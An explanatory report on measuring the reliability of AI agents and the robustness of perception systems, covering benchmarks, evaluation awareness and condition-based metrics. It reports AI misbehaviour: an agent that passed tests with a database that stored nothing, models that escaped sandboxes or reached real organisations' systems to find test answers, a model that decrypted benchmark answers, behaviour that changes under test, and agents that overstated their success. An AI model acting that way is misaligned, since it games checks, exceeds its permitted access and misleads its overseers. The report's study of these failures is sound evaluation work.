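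Lin and colleagues also recommend deciding what to record before a system goes into service, because some information can't be recovered later. For school buses, the most useful record would be how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered each week, along with the software version and any advice from remote staff. NHTSA could then compare violations per encounter before and after 17 November 2025, and separate the software's mistakes from those of the remote staff.

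## Do AI agents behave in use as they do in tests?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, usually with a language model choosing each one. To rebook a flight, for example, it might look up the booking, search for seats, ask the customer a question and then change the record. Driverless cars also act on their surroundings, but most AI agents work through software tools such as web browsers and databases.

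An agent's environment consists of the tools, web pages, databases and users it interacts with. A tester can give a chatbot a fixed list of questions, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so the tester has to supply an environment that responds to them. The score therefore depends on both the agent and the environment. An agent may fail because it chose a bad action, or because a search tool returned nothing or a simulated customer left out the booking number.

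Faults in the test environment can change the results considerably. τ-bench tests customer-service agents using simulated customers, company databases and tools for actions such as issuing refunds. Researchers found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. Accuracy improved for all the agents tested when Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues left those tasks out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

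Tests on the live web can get easier over time even if nobody changes the questions. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information online, but some of its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories, where an agent can come across them while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

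### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks usually report how often an agent completes a task on one try. A company that uses an agent for the same kind of refund all day needs it to succeed every time. If an agent has a probability $p$ of completing a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its probability of succeeding in all $k$ tries is

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time completes the task in all of eight tries only $0.9^8 = 43\%$ of the time.

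| Success on one try | Success in all eight tries |
|---|---|
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

The similar-looking term pass@k usually means at least one success in $k$ tries. The 90% agent is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, so confusing the two measures would turn a 43% result into one near 100%.

Real tries may not be independent, partly because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and has an even chance on each try at the other 20%. Its average is still 90%, but it succeeds in all eight tries on about 80% of tasks, because all its failures fall on the harder 20%. Differences in difficulty can only raise this figure, so an agent that averages 90% should succeed in all eight tries on at least 43% of tasks, if its tries at each task are independent.

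Tries can also share a cause of failure. If a tool is down for an afternoon, or one faulty cloud server handles the whole session, all eight tries may fail together. And one try can affect the next. If a flight has seven seats left and the tester does not reset the database, the first seven bookings succeed and the eighth fails. The agent then averages 87.5% but never succeeds in all eight tries.

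In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehta (2025) tested six agents on simulated business tasks. One agent completed 72.3% of tasks on a single try and 58.3% on all eight tries. If the tasks had been equally hard and the tries independent, it would have completed about 7% on all eight. The agent probably handled some tasks reliably and failed at others almost every time.

The exact numbers are doubtful, though, because Mehta measured single tries on 300 tasks and repeated tries on a sample of 60. Another agent succeeded on 70.3% of tasks in a single try and on 72.8% in all eight tries, which would be impossible on the same set of tasks.

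### Measuring an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University drew four dimensions of reliability from how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. They defined 12 metrics to measure these dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, interfaces change or users rephrase a request |
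| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how severe the consequences are |

To measure the consistency of outcomes, an evaluator runs each of $T$ tasks several times. If $s_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task $t$, the score is

$$C = \frac{(2s_1 - 1)^2 + (2s_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2s_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

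A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds exactly half the time. Two agents with 80% accuracy can therefore score very differently. An agent that always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and never the other 20 scores 1. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task scores about 0.36 over many runs. The consistent agent is easier to use because its operator can learn which tasks to give to a person.

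With few runs, the formula makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with an even chance of success on each task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 with the five runs per task that Rabanser and colleagues used. An earlier preprint stated the calculation incorrectly, so consistency scores quoted from different versions may not be comparable.

The three robustness metrics use one formula. The evaluator measures accuracy under normal conditions, $Acc_0$, and again after a change:

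$$R = \min\left(\frac{Acc_{\text{changed}}}{Acc_0},\ 1\right)$$

The evaluator simulates tool faults by introducing errors such as timeouts. To change the environment, the evaluator might use a new date format or rename a data field. Rephrased prompts have the same meaning in different words, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when tools fail has a fault robustness of 0.9. One whose accuracy falls from 40% to 38% scores 0.95, although it completes far fewer tasks in both conditions.

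The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide disastrous behavior that occurs only 1% of the time.

### Reliability and accuracy in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Besides the repeated runs, they tried five rewordings of each instruction and injected tool faults with a probability of 20%.

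Over the two years, accuracy improved much more than reliability, which rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Even the newest models often completed a task in one run and failed it in another. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

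Most models performed well despite tool faults and changed interfaces, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. The faults and interface changes may have been too mild to separate good agents from poor ones, since most scores were close to the maximum. Newer models gave more accurate estimates of their overall chance of success. On GAIA, however, their confidence estimates were no better than those of older models at distinguishing failed tasks from successful ones, and some of the latest models did worse. An operator who sends low-confidence cases to a person would still miss many failures.

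Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violations involved incorrect charges or refunds, and severe ones were rare.

An agent's consistency cannot be entirely independent of its capability, although Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as independent of capability. An agent with average accuracy $a$ must have an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is 0.25 at 75% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Agents that become accurate enough must therefore also become consistent, at least on the tasks in the benchmark.

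The test settings may also have affected the comparison. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could. They could not do this for reasoning models, which ran on their providers' default settings and may look less consistent as a result. Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might change the results. All of these were laboratory tests, so they do not show how often the same agents failed when customers used them.

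### The database that did not store data

An agent can pass every test and still produce a program that is useless in practice. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values and would have lost real customers' data. The benchmark generated its test data by a predictable rule, so the program kept only the rule's starting number and recalculated each value when it was needed.

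Krentsel and colleagues trace such failures to two gaps. The requirement gap is any mismatch between what users want and the written requirements. Nobody had written down that the database must keep whatever values its users supply, because it seemed too obvious to mention. The model gap is any mismatch between the test conditions and the real ones ("model" here means a representation of the environment, not an AI model). The test relied on values being predictable, but real users can store anything.

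Random test values would have prevented this shortcut, but the requirements would still have been incomplete. An agent could have kept the values only in temporary memory and lost them in a crash.

In the notation of Krentsel and colleagues, a test or proof $E$ checks whether a program $P$ meets the written requirements $R$ under an environment model $M$:

$$E(P, R, M) = \text{pass}$$

Users want an AI system to do what they intend in the real world. Even a mathematical proof that the system meets its written requirements in a model of the world does not show that the requirements match the users' intent or that the model matches the world. A proof does remove another source of error, the evaluation gap, in which tests miss a violation of the written requirements.

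Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can, in general, certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it. For example, a manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has issued one. Even a more detailed description of the environment may omit something important, and the environment keeps changing. The exceptions are narrow, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Engineers can list all 65,536 pairs of inputs and the correct answer for each, though that list does not cover the circuit's heat or power use.

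Software engineers faced both gaps long before AI. Agents make these gaps more dangerous because an agent can try many versions of a program against the same tests, and so find shortcuts that a person might never think of. Agents may also lack a human programmer's sense of what a database is for. More AI reviewers help only partly if they all work from the same incomplete requirements. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) instead relies on human approval for the requirement gap and evidence from the running system for the model gap.

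The test environment can differ from what its designers assumed. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test used a previously unknown flaw to escape its sandbox, the isolated area where it was supposed to run. It then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and accessed real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

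### The origin of the 37% gap

The often-repeated figure of a 37% gap between agents' performance in lab tests and in live use comes from Mehta's November 2025 paper. The paper introduced CLEAR, a framework for scoring agents on cost, latency (response time), efficacy, assurance and reliability. Mehta gives the figure three times but did not measure it.

Mehta's citation leads to *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), a report from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Shu and colleagues compared a single agent with a team in which a supervisor agent gave work to specialists:

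| Type of task | Single agent | Team of agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 53% | 90% | 37 points |
| Travel planning | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Mortgages | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

The 37 points are the difference between one agent, which succeeded on about 16 of 30 software tasks, and several agents, which succeeded on about 27. Both results came from the lab, where language models played the users, simulated the tools and judged whether the agents had succeeded. The report does not compare lab and production performance, so Mehta probably misread it.

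Mehta's own experiments do not supply the missing evidence, because they did not follow the agents into production. Fifteen people who lead AI deployments at companies rated how ready the agents were for use. Their ratings correlated more strongly with the CLEAR score (0.83) than with accuracy alone (0.41). Mehta describes this as predicting production success, but the experts were giving opinions about test results.

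### OpenAI's comparison of tests and production

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents behave in tests and in use. Their study, which OpenAI published in November 2026, covers long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. They define the gap as the difference between a model's performance on an evaluation and its performance on production decisions that test a comparable distinction.

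All six models had lower success rates in the evaluations than in comparable production situations, and for some the difference was substantial. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they detect a test. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being in a test.

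Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the agents misjudged the purpose of the evaluation. Models often write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, and they guess what it measures. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed wrong. For example, an agent that has to delete old files might see a warning that one folder is still in use. It may delete the folder anyway if it takes the task as a test of persistence, but it is more likely to stop and ask if it thinks the test is about caution.

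To test this explanation, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the agents. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their success. Naming the correct objective shifted success substantially, and naming an incorrect one shifted it substantially in the opposite direction. What an agent is told about a test's purpose can therefore change its behaviour.

The experiment does not establish how much of the gap comes from wrong guesses. Telling an agent the correct objective also gives it a strong hint about what to do, which workers who use agents do not normally provide. The link between wrong guesses and larger gaps is based on only six models, which may differ in other ways.

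An agent could score differently in an evaluation and in production simply because the situations differ. Suppose it handles 95% of clear warnings correctly and 60% of ambiguous ones. If half the warnings in the evaluation are ambiguous but only a tenth of those in production are, it will score 77.5% in the evaluation and 91.5% in production, even though it handles each kind of warning the same way in both. Hsu and Arnesen tried to compare similar decisions, but matching them exactly is difficult. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* makes the related point that a model may treat a test as real and still act differently in deployment, because the test did not represent that setting accurately.

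Outsiders would struggle to check the result. OpenAI acknowledges that AI companies usually cannot share real conversations with independent researchers, because they are private.

### Other evidence on awareness of tests

Some independent evidence suggests that a model's response depends on what it thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning described a test of instruction-following than when it described a test of its boundaries. This could help to explain why studies disagree about whether awareness of being tested makes models safer. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that models may also comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences.

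*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment on a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. One sentence was added to a task that tempts agents to cheat, telling them that it was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The Fable 5.2 result seems to contradict OpenAI's, but the added sentence mentions behaviour, so it hints at the objective as well as announcing a test. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

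Knowing how often a model detects tests does not show how much its behaviour changes. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. A model may also react to signs of a test without mentioning them, which weakens studies that rely on its written reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitoring a model's output will miss such cases.

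Building tests from real use can reduce these problems. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers had a new model reply to past user conversations, to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by more than half, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. A set of deliberately challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13, which is close to chance.

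Agents' behaviour also varies from one setting to another. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used language models to check about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection and some from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. Agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of the public sessions but only 0.1% of Transluce's. The cause is unclear because the users, tasks and mix of models differed. Still, a test that matched the rate in one set of sessions could be far off for the other.

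## How should robustness to changing conditions be measured?

Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up as operating conditions change. To measure it, an evaluator tests the system under several conditions and then interprets the scores together. There are at least six ways to interpret them, and the choice can change which system looks best.

### Six measures applied to two systems

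Suppose two camera systems detect pedestrians with the following accuracy, in per cent:

| | Clear weather | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98 | 90 | 70 |
| System B | 92 | 90 | 86 |

Let $a_c$ be a system's accuracy in condition $c$, $k$ the number of conditions, and $w_c$ the share of use in condition $c$. At this site, 90% of use is in clear weather, 7% in rain and 3% at night.

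| Measure | Formula | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_c a_c$ | 86.0 | 89.3 | How accurate is the system if every condition counts equally? |
| Average weighted by use | $\sum_c w_c a_c$ | 96.6 | 91.7 | How often will it be right at this site? |
| Worst condition | $\min_c a_c$ | 70 | 86 | How low does accuracy fall in any listed condition? |
| Drop from the clean score | $a_{\text{clear}} - \frac{1}{2}(a_{\text{rain}} + a_{\text{night}})$ | 18 | 4 | How much accuracy is lost when conditions get harder? |
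| Error relative to a baseline | $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{E_{\text{rain}}}{E^{\text{base}}_{\text{rain}}} + \frac{E_{\text{night}}}{E^{\text{base}}_{\text{night}}}\right)$ | 62.5% | 42.5% | How does it compare with a known system in the hard conditions? |
| Accuracy beyond prediction | $a_{\text{night}} - \hat{a}_{\text{night}}$ | −12 | +13 | Does it do better at night than its clear-weather score predicts? |

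Lower is better for the drop and the relative error. B does better on every measure except the average weighted by use, which predicts how often the system will be right. The plain average gives each condition a third of the weight, but few sites would have use split that evenly. If rain stays at 7% of use, A has the higher weighted average until night makes up about 25%.

A site with little night-time use could still reject A, because 30 errors in every 100 night-time cases may be too many when the errors involve pedestrians. A sensible rule is to set a minimum accuracy for each dangerous condition and choose the system with the best weighted average among those that meet every minimum. If the minimum at night is 80%, only B qualifies.

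The lowest measured score tends to exaggerate how bad the worst condition is. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time in each of 20 conditions, and the evaluator tests 100 images per condition. Each score has a standard error of 3 points, so the lowest of the 20 will be about 84% on average, by chance alone. Testing the lowest-scoring condition again on new images removes this bias.

The drop from the clean score doesn't measure how good the system was to begin with, and neither does the ratio that Rabanser and colleagues used for agents.

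The relative error depends on the baseline. The baseline in the table is an older system with error rates of 10% in clear weather, 20% in rain and 40% at night. A's error rates in rain and at night are 10% and 30%, or 50% and 75% of the baseline's. If the evaluator also includes clear weather, A's average relative error is 48% and B's is 55%, so A does better. Dividing by the baseline's error gives more weight to conditions in which the baseline did well, in this case clear weather.

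The last measure, often called effective robustness, requires results from many other systems. The evaluator plots their accuracy in clear weather against their accuracy at night and fits a line. Suppose the line is

$$\hat{a}_{\text{night}} = 1.5\,a_{\text{clear}} - 65$$

It predicts 82% at night for A and 73% for B, so A's actual score of 70% is 12 points lower than predicted and B's 86% is 13 points higher. This measure helps researchers tell whether a new training method improves robustness or only general accuracy, but it is less useful to a buyer, who needs the actual scores. Evaluators should therefore publish the score and number of test cases for every condition, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

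### Choosing the conditions

The easiest approach is synthetic corruption, in which software adds effects such as fog or blur to existing test images. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It contains ImageNet photographs altered by 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital effects, each at five levels of severity, for 75 conditions in total. The objects and correct answers stay the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the effect. But added fog only approximates real fog, and software adds the effects after the camera has processed the picture.

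For each kind of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

A relative version of the measure first subtracts each model's error on clean images. ResNet-50, a later network, had 55% of AlexNet's error on clean images and, on average, 77% of its error on corrupted ones. The relative version, however, showed no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet, and possibly a decline, so the later networks did better on corrupted images because they were better at recognising objects in general.

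Another approach is to collect data from places or times that really differ. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) did this in *WILDS*, whose datasets include satellite images and slides of human tissue. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), even methods that excel on synthetic tests still lose a lot of accuracy on the ten WILDS datasets. Natural data are more realistic, but several things usually change at once. If a model does worse on slides from a new hospital, the cause could be the scanner, the stain or the patients.

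Evaluators can also search for the conditions in which a system does worst. They might test a few hundred random settings of fog, light and camera angle, keep the worst ten, vary those slightly and repeat. An adversarial test is an extreme version of this search, which looks for the small change to an input that reduces performance the most. Searching is a good way to find faults to fix, but it doesn't show how often users will meet them, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none.

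A mathematical proof called a certificate can sometimes guarantee that changes below a certain size to a single input will not alter the model's output. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, recommend combining certificates with adversarial tests. If a certificate for an image covers changes of up to 2% and an attack succeeds at 5%, the smallest change that alters the output lies between the two. Because a certificate guarantees only that the output will stay the same, a wrong answer can have one too.

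### Combinations of conditions

Conditions in use often occur together, and their effects may not add up. System A loses 8 points in rain and 28 at night, so adding the two losses gives an expected score of 62% on a rainy night. The real score could be much lower, for example if wet roads reflect headlights into the camera.

*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) measured such an effect in four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers gave each model a picture and some retrieved documents, then blurred the picture, added misleading documents, or did both. In every model, making both changes reduced accuracy by 17 to 43 percentage points more than the sum of the separate reductions, so testing each change on its own would have made all four models look safer than they were. The models were almost equally accurate on clean inputs, at 92.5% to 94.2%, but ranged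 from 41.3% to 59.9% under stress.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Four factors with three values each give $3^4 = 81$ combinations, and ten such factors give 59,049. Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, requires only that every pair of values from any two factors appears in at least one test. For four factors with three values each, nine tests are enough:

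| Test | Weather | Light | Lens | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Clean | Near |
| 2 | Clear | Dusk | Dusty | Medium |
| 3 | Clear | Night | Scratched | Far |
| 4 | Rain | Day | Dusty | Far |
| 5 | Rain | Dusk | Scratched | Near |
| 6 | Rain | Night | Clean | Medium |
| 7 | Fog | Day | Scratched | Medium |
| 8 | Fog | Dusk | Clean | Far |
| 9 | Fog | Night | Dusty | Near |

Rain occurs once with each kind of light, lens and distance, and every other value is likewise paired once with each value of the other factors. The reduction in tests grows with the number of factors. Ten factors with three values each need only about 15 tests.

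Pairwise testing can miss faults that occur only when three conditions combine. The table includes rain at night, rain with a dusty lens, and night with a dusty lens, but not all three together. The nine tests cover 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values, so if only one combination triggers a fault, the plan has a one-in-three chance of including it.

The method also suits ordinary software better than AI models. A program usually either passes a test or fails it, but a model is scored on accuracy, which takes many images to measure. Measuring an accuracy of around 90% with a margin of error of 3 points requires about 384 images, so nine tests need about 3,500 images and all 81 combinations would need about 31,000. Nine scores are too few to explain a bad result. If the model does poorly on test 9, the cause could be fog, darkness, dust or some combination. An evaluator should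 follow up with tests that change one factor at a time.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that accuracy on clean data often predicts accuracy under other conditions. If it always did, separate robustness tests would add little. The paper compared many models on variants of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on satellite and wildlife images. Models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data, and when the two accuracies were plotted against each other, the points lay close to a line. The pattern held across different model designs, training set sizes and training times, but it was weaker for some synthetic corruptions and for tissue slides from the WILDS benchmark.

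*Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that researchers usually judge the strength of the pattern by $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. A high $R^2$ means that clean accuracy is a good guide to which model will do better after the shift, but every model on the line could still lose 30 points of accuracy.

Many people took the pattern as evidence that models rarely rely on harmful shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives an example of one. If the cows in the training images usually stand on grass and the camels on sand, a model may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal. It will then do well on similar images but badly on cows in a desert. A model that relies more on the shortcut could score higher on the similar images and lower on the desert ones, which is the opposite of accuracy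 on the line.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) dispute that reading in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that popular benchmarks show the pattern because they don't contain shifts that make shortcuts harmful. In the example, such a benchmark would have new photographs of cows but hardly any in deserts.

A benchmark can also contain such images and hide their effect in the average, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Suppose 20% of the images in a shifted test set show cows on sand:

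| | Clean accuracy | Ordinary shifted images (80%) | Cows on sand (20%) | Whole shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 85% | 60% | 80.0% |
| Model 2 | 95% | 93% | 40% | 82.4% |

Model 2 does better on clean data and on the shifted set as a whole, as the line predicts, but much worse on cows in deserts. Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method that searches widely used benchmarks for subsets that don't fit this pattern, and found some. The images in these subsets share a recognisable theme, which makes the exceptions more convincing than those that would turn up by chance in a search through enough subsets.

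Faulty data can also reverse the pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make models with higher clean accuracy do worse after a shift. Miller and colleagues' 2021 observation still holds for the benchmarks they used, but it does not justify skipping tests at a particular site, especially if the model could have learned a shortcut that fails there.

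### Newer models and old corruption tests

ImageNet-C was meant to test models on image corruptions they had not met in training. Models now train on huge collections of web images, which include blurred, noisy and foggy pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off, and that high scores may reflect familiarity with the corruptions. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises the same concern about the standard benchmarks for changes of style and setting.

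LAION-C replaces the familiar image distortions with six artificial ones, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people on it. People had outperformed models in earlier studies of this kind, but here the best models matched or beat the best people.

Which benchmark is better depends on the question. Rain is a poor test of how models handle the unexpected if they trained on rainy pictures, but that training isn't a problem for a buyer who wants to know how well a system works in rain. That buyer would learn little from LAION-C, because it tests models on distortions such as mosaics, which cameras don't produce.

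Vision-language models still have large weaknesses under much simpler changes. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used 42 kinds of image change at three strengths and seven that are either on or off, such as flipping the picture, for a total of 133 conditions. The results below are averages over nine of the models on MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the image:

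| Change to the image | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 points |
| Mild "glass blur", which scrambles nearby pixels | 8.1 points |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 points |
| Upside-down picture | 10.3 points |

How bad an image looked to a person was therefore a poor guide to how hard it was for the models. Resampling the image caused the largest losses, up to 34 points, and stretching it like rubber was almost as harmful. Many camera systems routinely resize images, so evaluators should test the effects of resizing as carefully as those of weather. Some of the losses in the table may not be real errors, because Saxena and colleagues kept the answers fixed even though inverting the colours changes the right answer to "What colour is the car?"

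The choice of measure changed which model looked most robust. On the harder MMMU-Pro questions, the smallest Qwen model scored 31.5% on clean images and, on average, about half a point more on altered ones. The largest InternVL model scored 42.0% on clean images and lost about 0.8 points on altered ones. The Qwen model is more robust if measured by the drop from the clean score, but the InternVL model scored about nine points higher on altered images.

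The Qwen model had little to lose, because it scored about 24% with no image at all. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each loss by the accuracy that the image adds:

$$RCE = \frac{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{altered}}}{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{no image}}}$$

A value of 100% means the altered image is no more useful than no image. Any robustness test of a vision-language model should include this no-image score, because otherwise a model that ignores the image will appear perfectly robust.

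The measure also affects whether accurate models seem more robust. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. In Saxena and colleagues' results, models with high clean accuracy tended to have low error on altered images relative to a baseline. This is partly because that error includes questions the model would have got wrong without the alterations.

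### Variation between training runs

A developer who trains the same model twice on the same data usually gets two slightly different models, because training begins with random weights and takes the examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, trained image classifiers and forecasting models in 186 set-ups, with 100 seeds for each (18,600 runs).

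A good average did not reliably indicate a narrow spread across runs. For forecasting models, average error correlated moderately (0.42) with the gap between the best and worst runs. For image classifiers, the correlation was 0.21 and not statistically significant. Forecasting models averaged 2.8 unusually bad runs per 100 and image classifiers averaged 1.0, whereas a bell curve would give fewer than one.

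An unusually bad run does not necessarily produce a bad model. Coakley and Gundersen, who warn of catastrophic failures, count a run as an outlier if it is far from the others relative to their normal spread, which can be tiny. One small image classifier averaged 91.2% after full training, with only 1.2 points between its best and worst runs. After a twentieth of the training, the average was 75.9% and the gap was 11 points.

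The study varied only the seed and kept the operating conditions constant, so it doesn't show how much accuracy in rain or at night varies between runs. It could vary more than the overall score does. Coakley and Gundersen cite earlier work by Pham and colleagues in which differences in hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% but accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%.

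A buyer can test the one trained copy they receive, so the spread in results between training seeds matters more when the supplier retrains the model for an update. System A's accuracy at night could then fall from 70% to 60% while its accuracy in clear weather stays at 98%, and the average weighted by use would drop by only 0.3 points. Each update therefore needs a new test in every important condition.

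### Wildfire coordinators trained under fixed conditions

Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, show how training conditions can limit a system later. They trained software by trial and error, over 150,000 simulated fires, to coordinate ten firefighting aircraft. Every ten minutes, the software chose a tactic for each aircraft, such as protecting towns or water sources. They scored its performance, with a score near 1 meaning little damage and a negative score usually meaning that the fire escaped the area.

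The researchers trained one coordinator on fires in Palisades, California, where most fires were easy to contain. They trained another on a harder setting in the Pyrenees, and a third on both. They tested all three on 1,000 fires in each place and on the Greek island of Salamis, where none of them had trained.

| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
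| Trained on Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule, no training | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The coordinator trained on Palisades was excellent there but did worse than a simple fixed rule in the other two places. A test in Palisades alone would not have revealed this, because the Palisades-trained coordinator scored almost the same there as the one trained on both.

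Even within one place, a test can be too narrow if some detail never changes. A coordinator trained on Pyrenees fires that always started at the same point scored 0.927 on those fires. When the starting points varied, its score fell to −0.069, below the 0.017 of the coordinator trained on varied fires.

To separate a difficult place from a poor coordinator, Çetinkaya and colleagues calculate regret, the gap between a system's score $m_c(a)$ and the best score that any tested system achieved in the same condition:

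$$R_c(a) = \max_{a'} m_c(a') - m_c(a)$$

A score of 0.017 in the Pyrenees is very low, but the regret is only 0.001, so the best of the tested coordinators would hardly have done better. The coordinator trained on Palisades has a regret of 0.131 on Palisades itself. Camera system A has a regret of 16 points at night, and camera system B has a regret of 6 points in clear weather. Regret can be misleading if every tested system is poor, since the best of them still has a regret of zero.

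The weather tests also show why evaluators need moderately difficult conditions. In mild weather, every approach, including random tactics, scored about 0.995 in Palisades, so the test could not separate them. In hotter, drier and windier weather, the three trained coordinators scored between 0.326 and 0.380, and the two untrained approaches scored below 0.15.

These results come from a simulator that gives perfect information about the fire and in which aircraft always follow orders. Çetinkaya and colleagues also seem to have trained each coordinator only once. Testing on 1,000 fires reduces the effect of chance in the choice of fires, but not in training. The Palisades coordinator's failure elsewhere is probably too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the small overall lead of the coordinator trained on both places over the one trained only on the Pyrenees.

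### The objection that no list is complete

Every measure in this section covers only the conditions that evaluators chose to test. They can add snow, glare and insects on the lens, but users will still encounter conditions they left out. Even a tested condition has untested levels of severity. Saxena and colleagues found that mild glass blur sometimes did more harm than strong glass blur, so passing a test at the highest severity does not guarantee good results at lower ones.

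The usual response is to claim robustness only under stated conditions. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, cite an international standard that defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which nobody can test. They recommend stating an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system should work. In their example, a model looks for faulty welds in photographs, and experts set limits on the brightness of the image, its rotation (30 degrees either way) and how far the part may shift in the picture (5 millimetres).

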